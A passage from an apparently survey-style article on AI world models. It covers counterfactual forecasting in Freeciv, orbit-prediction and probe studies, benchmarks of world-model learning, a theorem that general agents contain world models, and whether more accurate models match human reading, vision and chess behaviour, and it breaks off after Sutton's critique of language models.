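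Nobody can test causal forecasts directly in the real world, because history happens only once, but Lee and colleagues can do so in the game Freeciv. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the altered game continue. This shows what would happen if someone made that change. They could also replay the same position many times with different random numbers, and compare a forecast of 60% with how often the event occurs instead of with a single yes or no.

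These experiments are still small. Lee and colleagues have tried only two kinds of change and call the results demonstrations. Across 30 models, scores on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so skill at one only partly predicts skill at the other. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas people and governments adapt. Forecasting the effects of an action is closely related to having a model of one's environment, which researchers also test in other ways.

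## Testing whether a system has a model of its environment

Tests of world models measure three things: how accurately a system predicts the next observation, whether it has learned the rules that produce the observations, and whether it can use those rules when it acts. They measure these separately because a system can do well at one and still fail at the next.

The history of astronomy shows the difference. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses and also applies to motions they don't describe, such as the flight of a cannonball. Engineers use Newton's law to decide when to fire a spacecraft's engines.

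### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (Nobody acts in this task, so "world model" has a broader meaning here, close to Zhu's: a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics.)

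Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task. It had to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already relied on this law should need few examples. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor.

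They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to describe the network's outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

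This test is fair even though a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues gave the network two force values from every test system, which is enough to make up for the unknown mass. When they also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A few examples usually fit many possible patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. The probe checks whether a network tends to settle on patterns that depend only on the true state of the environment.

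The simplest case is a counter that moves along a row of five squares. A network sees sequences of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict the next move. The state is the square where the counter now stands. The probe has four steps:

1. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random. They make a small dataset of 100 move sequences, each with the label of the square where it ends.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network to predict these labels.
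3. They repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. They give every copy the same new sequences and compare its answers for pairs of sequences.

If two sequences end on the same square, a copy should give them the same label. If they end on different squares, the labels should often differ. Writing m(x) for a copy's answer to sequence x, the two scores are:

- respecting state: P(m(x) = m(x′)) when x and x′ have the same state;
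- distinguishing state: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) when x and x′ have different states.

Both scores are necessary, because a network that gives every sequence the same label always treats sequences with the same state alike but never tells different states apart. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, where the state is a set of continuous numbers, they instead compare the distances between a network's predictions with the distances between the predictions of a model that is given the true state. The orbit network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

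They also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Five squares, LSTM (an older type of network) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Five squares, transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, transformer with no earlier training on games | 0.71 | 0.84 |

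On their original task, all the trained networks gave a legal move as their top prediction every time on the five squares and about 90% of the time in Othello. But training on 20 million Othello games did not make the transformer more likely to base new answers on the board.

The networks seem to have learned which moves are legal instead. On the three middle squares, all three moves are legal and equally likely, so a network can predict the next move perfectly without telling these squares apart. Similarly, when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. This matters in practice because networks with better probe scores were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as predicting which player had more discs.

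### Two replies about the orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law and blame the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, which was random at first. The network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that after training the codes matched the true positions only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

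Liu and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with added noise to make the networks robust to small errors. They varied how many recent positions a network received as input, and used linear probes to find out what it had learned. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to reproduce a quantity such as force.

| Positions visible | Fit to force (R²) | Fit to the ellipse (R²) | Error when predicting far ahead |
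|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it, as Kepler did, while a network given only two has to predict from the force. Fitting an ellipse gave better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so a researcher choosing the most accurate network would have rejected the one that came closest to Newton's law. But the task was easier than the original because all the stars had the same mass, and the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass.

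Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to this test in *The Observer Effect in World Models* because fine-tuning changes a network and can destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. All the fine-tuning examples had a star of the same mass, and Internò and colleagues think this narrow data caused the network to lose what it had learned about speed and distance.

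Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovae badly. Linear probes recovered little information about the explosion's energy from them, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

These are good reasons to distrust fine-tuning as a measure, but they don't show that the orbit network uses Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues count as only partial success. A linear probe can also find information that the network never uses, as Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out. The network may well encode the force roughly but not use it when learning something new.

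Video generators can have a similar weakness. *WorldExam* (2026) tested 20 video world models. Those that let a user control a figure in the scene moved the figure precisely, but the terrain, objects and other characters often didn't respond. A video may follow the user's commands perfectly and still be physically wrong, for example if someone walks through a stack of boxes without disturbing them.

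### Exploring first and answering later

Linear probes need access to a network's internal values, and fine-tuning can't be used on people. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a protocol that tests only behaviour so that people and machines can take the same test. The system first explores an environment freely, with no reward or score, and can try any action and restart any number of times. It is told the type of challenge that will follow but not the details. It then faces a scored challenge in a modified version of the environment. A system trained for a reward might only have memorised how to earn it, and the modifications make memorised routines less useful.

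AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble arcade games, and others simulate things like growing plants. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results on different occasions. Each world has three challenges, making 129 in all:

- **Masked frame prediction.** The system sees a recording with parts hidden and chooses which of six options belongs in the last frame.
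- **Change detection.** One of the world's rules changes at some point, and the system has to say when. A late answer earns partial credit, and an answer that is too early earns nothing.
- **Planning.** The system has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's on all three types of challenge and in every world. Across the models, scores rose steadily with computing cost per problem in 25 worlds but not in the other 18.

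The program that runs each world determines the right answers, so people serve here as a baseline rather than as something to imitate. The baseline is high because twenty people attempted each problem and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, whereas each model had one attempt. If five people solve a planning problem and fifteen fail, the human score is 1, although the average is 0.25. Warrier and colleagues sensibly chose this measure because some online participants make little effort, but it compares the models with people who did well rather than with the average participant. People also watched a moving picture, while the models read grids written out as lists of colour names.

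Part of the gap may come from how the models explored. People restarted at least once in every world and then tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter might repeat a trial with one change. Claude did not restart at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also often stuck to the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after recognising that the test contradicted them. Warrier and colleagues caution that they have not shown that more restarts would raise a model's score. All five models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these results can't show how large the gap is today.

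### Why a capable agent must contain a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine could behave intelligently without a world model, by responding directly to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

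The theorem measures competence by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. An agent meets a regret bound of δ if, for every goal in a given set,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent would repair a machine 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must repair it at least 72% of the time. Each goal is either a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching a workshop and then picking up a tool, or a choice between several such sequences.

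Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that its rules never change. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. The rules are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

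|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.24 when *n* is 11, 0.075 when *n* is 101, and 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. An agent that can handle very long sequences must therefore contain an accurate model even if it fails fairly often.

The extraction works by making the agent bet. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to infer this probability from a robot's behaviour. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and succeed if the door opens at most *k* times in the next ten presses, or turn right first and succeed if the door opens more than *k* times.

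| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best first move changes from right to left at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A robot with a regret of 10% must make the same choices, because the worse bet never has more than about 62% of the better bet's chance of success. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

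Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem guarantees little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the bound without having learned about rare accidents. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that can achieve only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for the next step, but not how likely that action is to work, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from its policy. Finally, the theorem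 shows that an agent's policy contains information about the environment, but it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

The goals in the proof are also rather artificial. The robot's first move is a bet on the probability we want to know, so prediction is partly built into the theorem's definition of competence. Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that the proof needs only a small set of these goals and that other kinds of task would probably work too. If they are right, the result is more relevant to ordinary work, but they have not identified a set of everyday tasks that would be enough.

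### Random actions and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by flipping a coin would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. When δ is below 1/2, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, although the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never acts at random. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences, are enough for agents that don't act at random. With these goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

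The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Cifuentes acknowledges that this extension is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers even an agent whose sensors reveal nothing. Such an agent can make the right first move and then wander at random until it has achieved the goal, perhaps without ever noticing that it has. It needs to know the odds only because the goals are defined by the true state. If they were defined by what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the hidden rules. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, since wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

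### Testing behaviour or testing prediction

In principle, a broad test of behaviour can reveal more than a test of prediction. An agent that does well on enough long and varied goals must have learned what its actions lead to, whereas a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. Narrow tests of behaviour don't have this advantage. For example, the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula, did well in the nuPlan driving tests.

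The theorem is difficult to apply to a real agent because regret depends on how well the best possible agent would do, which testers rarely know outside small simulations. A poor result is also hard to interpret, because an agent may have an accurate model and still plan badly. A test of prediction or a linear probe could then find knowledge that the agent's behaviour does not show, so developers who want to know why an agent failed will need these tests as well as behavioural ones.

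The theorem holds for any training method, so it applies to systems that copy people. If a person could meet the regret bound, a perfect copy of that person's policy would meet it too, and would therefore contain a model of the environment, even if it was trained only to predict human actions. But the copy would have to respond well to every goal in the set, including goals that never appear in the recordings it was trained on. Researchers separately dispute whether language models have learned such a model of the world.

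Robotics researchers rarely test prediction and action together. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveys 160 benchmarks published between 2017 and 2026 for robots, simulated agents and world models.

| What the benchmark scores | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Success at a task, with the system acting | 113 |
| Quality of a prediction or generated video, with no action | 43 |
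| Success at a task after turning a prediction into action | 4 |

Four world-model benchmarks, WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena, test whether a system's predictions are useful for acting. The others score only the prediction, so a good score doesn't show that a robot could do anything useful with it. Most task benchmarks measure what a system can do, but they accept any kind of system and don't compare systems that use a world model with those that don't.

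Jena and colleagues want benchmarks that run two kinds of controller on the same tasks. One would go straight from camera images and instructions to actions, and the other would predict what will happen and then plan. The difference in their success rates would show how much prediction helps. The benchmark should report this difference separately for each skill, because prediction ought to matter more when objects are hidden or a task is long.

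Jena and colleagues count 11 benchmarks that explicitly compare the two kinds of controller, but this is probably too many. Their survey's definition requires a benchmark to run both controllers, and at least five of the 11, including CoPhy (2019), only score predictions. None of the four that turn predictions into action compares the controllers skill by skill. Jena and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks can't show whether world models improve robots.

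## Whether more accurate models behave more like people

Developers usually try to make a model more accurate rather than more human-like, but improving its accuracy could also make it more human-like. Researchers have tested this by comparing many models of differing ability with the same human data, mainly in reading, vision and board games. Results vary between these areas and sometimes within one.

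### Reading times

People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect. To study this, researchers use surprisal, which is the log loss that a language model assigns to a word in its context:

surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words).

A word's surprisal rises as the probability the model gave it falls, from 0.69 at a probability of 1/2 to 6.9 at 1/1,000. An eye tracker records how long people look at each word of a text, and a language model is used to calculate each word's surprisal. In one common method, researchers predict the reading times from each word's length and frequency, then add surprisal and see how much the predictions improve. They treat the improvement as a measure of how closely the model's word probabilities match readers' expectations.

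For years, language models that were better at predicting the next word also fitted people's reading times better. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes how this changed. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell found that the relationship was linear. In 2023, Oh and Schuler followed newer models through their training on 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Fit improved for about the first two billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, and then got worse, although the models kept getting better at predicting words. Larger models also fitted worse than smaller ones.

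One proposed cause is that a large model has processed far more text than anyone could read, so it can predict rare words that surprise people. In an article about Iceland's 2010 volcanic eruption, for example, it might give the name Eyjafjallajökull a high probability, although most readers would slow down there. Oh and Schuler found that more powerful models give relatively low surprisal to rare nouns and adjectives, which makes the predicted reading times too short. Larger models also underestimate the time people spend on names and overestimate the time they spend on function words, such as "the" and "of".

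Another suspicion was that the models had memorised the test passages. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oh and others checked this by training models on text that did not contain those passages. The fit still got worse, so memorisation can't be the main cause.

In March 2026, Michaelov and Levy proposed that reading times depend largely on n-gram statistics, which are counts of short word sequences. The simplest version that uses context, the bigram, looks only at the previous word:

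p(tea | of) = (number of times "of tea" occurs) / (number of times "of" occurs).

Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to prepare each eye movement in advance. Michaelov and Levy calculate that the brain starts preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after the eyes first landed on the previous word. By then the reader has probably identified the previous word but not worked out how it fits into the passage. Michaelov and Levy therefore argue that an expectation based on the last word or two would be ready in time to affect the eye movement, but one based on the whole passage often would not.

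They first tested this by comparing plain word counts from six large collections of text with the reading times of 470 people. Single-word frequencies and bigrams (two-word sequences) fitted best, and longer sequences fitted progressively worse. Then they followed three families of language models through training. A model's surprisal fitted reading times best at about the stage when it most resembled surprisal from short sequences. The correlation between fit and resemblance to bigrams was between 0.97 and 0.99 for the time readers first spend on a word, in every family and on two sets of reading data.

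These correlations are very high, but they don't prove that resemblance to n-grams causes the better fit, because a model changes in many ways at once during training. Experiments that limit a model provide more direct support. Several groups have improved the fit by shortening the context a model can use, weakening its memory or making it favour recent words.

The result also depends on which human response researchers measure. The N400 is an electrical brain response that occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person encounters a word. Michaelov and Levy note that models trained on more data predict this response better. A language model can therefore become more like people by one measure and less like them by another.

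### Chinese readers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the decline also occurs in Chinese. They trained five models of different sizes on the same text, saved each one at 40 points during training, and compared them with three eye-tracking datasets. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on a word, averaged over the later part of training. Higher numbers are better, but they are affected by the size of the dataset, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

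| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Bigger models fitted better on the novel, but on the other texts the fit worsened beyond a certain size. On the news reports, the largest model fitted best after training on about 2.5 billion words and parts of words, close to the English figure.

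The n-gram explanation accounts for only some of this. On the news reports and encyclopedia passages, fit fell as the models' surprisal became less correlated with surprisal based on three-word sequences. But for the largest model, this correlation dropped by 0.19 on both the novel and the news reports, while fit fell from its peak by only 3% on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports.

Zhu and colleagues can't say what makes the novel different, because it is their only story and differs from the other texts in other ways too. Genre alone probably doesn't explain it, since the n-gram pattern held in one of Michaelov and Levy's English datasets that also came from people reading a novel. Better word prediction often seems to worsen the fit to reading times, but a study of a single text can't establish a general rule. The models in these studies are also small by current standards,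 with at most 12 billion parameters.

### Recognising objects

Research on vision followed a similar course. In 2013 and 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to name the objects in photographs responded to images much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Networks that were better at naming objects matched the neurons more closely, so neuroscientists hoped that progress in AI would keep producing better models of the brain.

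Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this is no longer true. They compared networks with three kinds of data from monkeys and people, and measured accuracy mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The first comparison used Brain-Score, a public benchmark. For each network, researchers fit a weighted sum of its internal values to recordings from monkey neurons, then test how well it predicts the neurons' responses to other images. The best scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet up to about 70%, where the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but more accurate networks scored lower.

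The second used recordings of how strongly neurons responded to different parts of the same image. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library, of which 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. Again the match with the neurons improved and then declined as accuracy rose. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that beat people at recognition, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

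For the third, people played an online game in which they marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched best had been trained to resist images altered to fool it, and its map of important pixels explained about half of the variation in the human marks. More accurate networks matched much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

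This last comparison suggests why the trend reversed. If photographs of certain objects often carry a watermark, a network that learns to use the watermark will score better on ImageNet while relying on information that people ignore.

The evidence is limited as a test of human-likeness because two of the three benchmarks measure monkeys' neurons rather than human behaviour, and a network could make the same decisions as people without resembling those neurons. Linsley and colleagues also cite several studies, published up to 2023, in which more accurate networks made decisions, and even mistakes, more like people's. As with reading, the direction of the trend depends on what researchers compare.

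The decline is also reversible. Linsley and colleagues trained networks with harmonization, a method that teaches a network to name the object while basing its decision on the parts of the image that people marked. Harmonized networks matched monkey neurons significantly better, and their sensitivity to altered images became more like people's. The match with monkey neurons is the more convincing result because the training used human marks and no recordings from monkeys. This result comes from the group that developed the method, so independent tests would be useful. Still, it suggests that networks of this kind can learn to see more like people if the training rewards it.

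### Predicting chess moves

In board games, researchers can compare a program's playing strength with how often it picks the move that a person made. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) did this with chess games from Lichess in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained nine networks, together called Maia, to predict human moves, each on 12 million games by players in a narrow range of ratings.

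They compared Maia with two engines designed to win. Stockfish searches possible continuations and uses rules to evaluate positions. Leela learned by playing against itself. For each program, the table gives its match rate with the group of players it predicted best.

| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early version | 26.3% |
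| Leela, intermediate version | 37.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia's worst result was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equalled the best result of any other engine. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did. A program looking for the best move will usually avoid such mistakes.

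Within each family of engines, however, the strongest version matched people best. Chess websites often limit Stockfish's search to give ordinary players a chance of beating it, but this doesn't make it more human-like, because its mistakes are not the ones people make. The strongest version of Stockfish usually predicted even fairly weak players better than the weaker versions did.

The trend was less clear in a later test. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Maia-2* that three versions of Leela all matched about 44% of human moves, although Stockfish again matched slightly more when it searched deeper.

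### How much search people do

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding tree search to Maia, so that it examined possible continuations before choosing a move, lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. It seemed that a program could play better only by playing somewhat less like a human.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that the effect depends on how far the search can depart from human play. Their search approximately maximises

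Σₐ Q(*a*) π(*a*) − λ KL(τ ‖ π).

Here Q(*a*) is the expected result of move *a*, π gives the probability that the program plays each move, and τ gives Maia's estimate of the probability that a human would play it. The KL term measures how far π departs from τ. The larger λ is, the more closely the program follows Maia instead of choosing whatever move looks strongest. In practice the researchers vary a related setting, c.

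| Search setting for the 1900-level Maia | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% |
| c = 10 (stays closest to Maia) | 53.6% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% |
| c = 0.5 (departs furthest from Maia) | 52.4% |

Most of the settings that Jacob and colleagues tried made the program both stronger and more human-like. Some won more than 90% of games against Maia without search and still predicted people's moves better than it did. A likely reason is that good players plan ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves does this imperfectly. Search also improved predictions more for stronger players, which fits this explanation. The best setting added 1.1 points of accuracy for players rated about 1900 but only 0.2 for those rated about 1100.

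The weakest Maia networks could outplay the people they imitated by always choosing the likeliest move, like the low-temperature networks in *Transcendence*. The strongest Maia network, however, played worse than the people it imitated. Search helped when imitation alone produced play that was too weak.

### Maia's successors

Later programs match people more often. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare several on the same 884,049 positions from fast games.

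| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Original Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. Its predictions are more consistent across skill levels. The predicted chance of finding the correct move should rise with the player's rating, and in Maia-2 it did so without interruption in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

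Maia-3 also uses the seven previous positions, which improved its predictions substantially. Earlier moves can reveal what a person is planning or has overlooked. A perfect player would have almost no use for this information, because the best move depends on the current position and a few details such as whether castling is still allowed.

Monroe and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and performance need not conflict, because the design behind Maia-3 also improved Leela by more than 100 rating points, a large gain for a top engine. But Maia-3 and Leela's network are separate networks. Maia-3 learned from human games, while Leela's network learned from Leela's games against itself. The result shows that the same design can serve both purposes, but it doesn't show that a single trained network does.

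Allie is better evidence that a single system can do both. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), it learned only from human games and searches longer in positions where people would think longer. It played at grandmaster level against opponents rated about 2500, and its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 points across ratings from 1000 to 2600. Search made Allie much better at matching its opponents' strength but barely changed how often it matched human moves.

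Even Maia-3 fails to predict 43% of players' moves, partly because people of equal strength play differently. *Matilda* (2026) reports that training Maia further on one player's games raised its match rate for that player by 4 to 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 games. A newer method, Maia4All, can model an individual from about 20 games.

### AlphaGo Zero and professional players

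People also find it hard to predict one another's moves. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network that predicted 55% of expert moves in the board game Go, as many as a very strong human player (6 dan) could.

Three years later, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared it with a network of the same design that had learned from human games. They tested how well each network predicted the next move and the winner in games between professionals.

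| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error in the last column is a Brier score, so lower is better. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network did, but it was better at predicting who would win. (According to one sentence in the paper's main text, the human-trained network predicted the winner better, but the paper's table of results contradicts this.) AlphaGo Zero also played better. With search added to both, it overtook the human-trained program within a day, and after three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

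The two standards rank the systems differently here, and the comparison is unusually direct because both scores come from the same human games. But the gap in predicting winners may partly reflect how the human-imitating network was trained. To prevent overfitting, Silver and colleagues gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight in that network's training. The network had also learned from amateur games, which probably made professional moves harder for it to predict.

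More self-play did not make AlphaGo Zero less human-like. The larger network, trained for 40 days, correctly predicted more professional moves than the smaller one, and the program built on it was much stronger. But these predictions came from the networks without search, and without search the larger network was only about as strong as the AlphaGo program that beat the European champion in 2015. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how closely the full program's moves resemble those of professionals.

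### When accuracy and human-likeness separate

In many of these cases, accuracy and human-likeness rise together while a model is weak, but can diverge once it is strong. To see why, suppose everyone gives the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time.

| Model | Correct answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with errors unrelated to people's | 60% | 56% |
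| As accurate as people, with errors unrelated to theirs | 80% | 68% |
| As accurate as people, with the same errors | 80% | 100% |
| Always right | 100% | 80% |

The weak model agrees with people when both are right (0.6 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.4 × 0.2), for a total of 56%. If its errors stay unrelated to people's as it improves, agreement keeps rising even after the model becomes more accurate than they are, and reaches 80% when the model makes no errors. Agreement falls only if the model first shares people's errors and then stops making them.

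This fits the experiments better than a rule that the two measures diverge at the human level. Small language models fitted reading times partly because they predicted rare words poorly, as people do, and further training removed that similarity. Stockfish was already far stronger than people, but deeper search mostly increased its match with them because it never made typically human mistakes. On Brain-Score, the turning point came at 70% accuracy, before any network recognised objects as well as people do.

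The calculation also explains why training on human data has such a large effect. A model that is always right can agree with these people on at most 80% of questions, and agreeing more often requires information about their errors. Maia and the harmonized networks were trained on data containing such information, as was Centaur, which learned from people's choices. Training a model to be accurate doesn't provide it, which may be why the Kreiman laboratory found almost no link between captioning scores and the ability to pass as human.

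Human-like behaviour can also help a system perform well. In Go, the network that learned from human games was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, because copying experts is a quick way to become competent. AlphaGo Zero caught up within a day of self-play. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then improved by self-play, later lost by 89 games to 11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

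The advantage can last longer when success depends on what other players do. Jacob and colleagues applied a similar method to a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, in which several players move at the same time and must anticipate one another. A program that searched for good moves while staying close to human play predicted people as accurately as pure imitation did, and played much better. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the same approach greatly improved performance and predicted people at least as well as imitation. The Diplomacy games were against other programs, so they don't directly show how well the method works with human players.

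We might expect a benefit with people because they rely on shared conventions. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a junction where drivers from all four directions must stop. Self-driving cars that practised only with one another might develop an efficient order for crossing, but a car that used that order among human drivers could cause a crash.

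## Whether language models imitate people or predict the world

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. A model that learns to predict the next words of a weather report might therefore be learning how people write about rain, how rain behaves, or both. Researchers disagree about which of these models learn, and about whether a model that starts from human text can exceed the knowledge of the people who wrote it.

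### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the best-known critic of language models on this point. He gave his reasons in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in 2025 as *Richard Sutton*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A world model predicts what will happen, but a language model predicts what a person would say. People have a model of the world, and copying what they say does not provide one.
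2. The next token (a word or part of a word) is the language model's own action. It is what the model should say, and not a prediction of how the world will respond.
3. Since the model makes no real prediction about the response, nothing that happens can surprise it, and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens.
4. A system with no goal and no prediction to check has no ground truth, so nothing makes one answer better than another. Knowledge taken from people can be a useful starting point only if there is a truth for it to approximate.

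Sutton concludes that language models are the wrong foundation even for systems that will later learn from experience, because he thinks training on text offers no way to check whether an action or a prediction is right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and someone building a world model can test a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true. In the terms used for the recorded driver, Sutton regards a language model as a policy without a world model.

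### Text as a record of events

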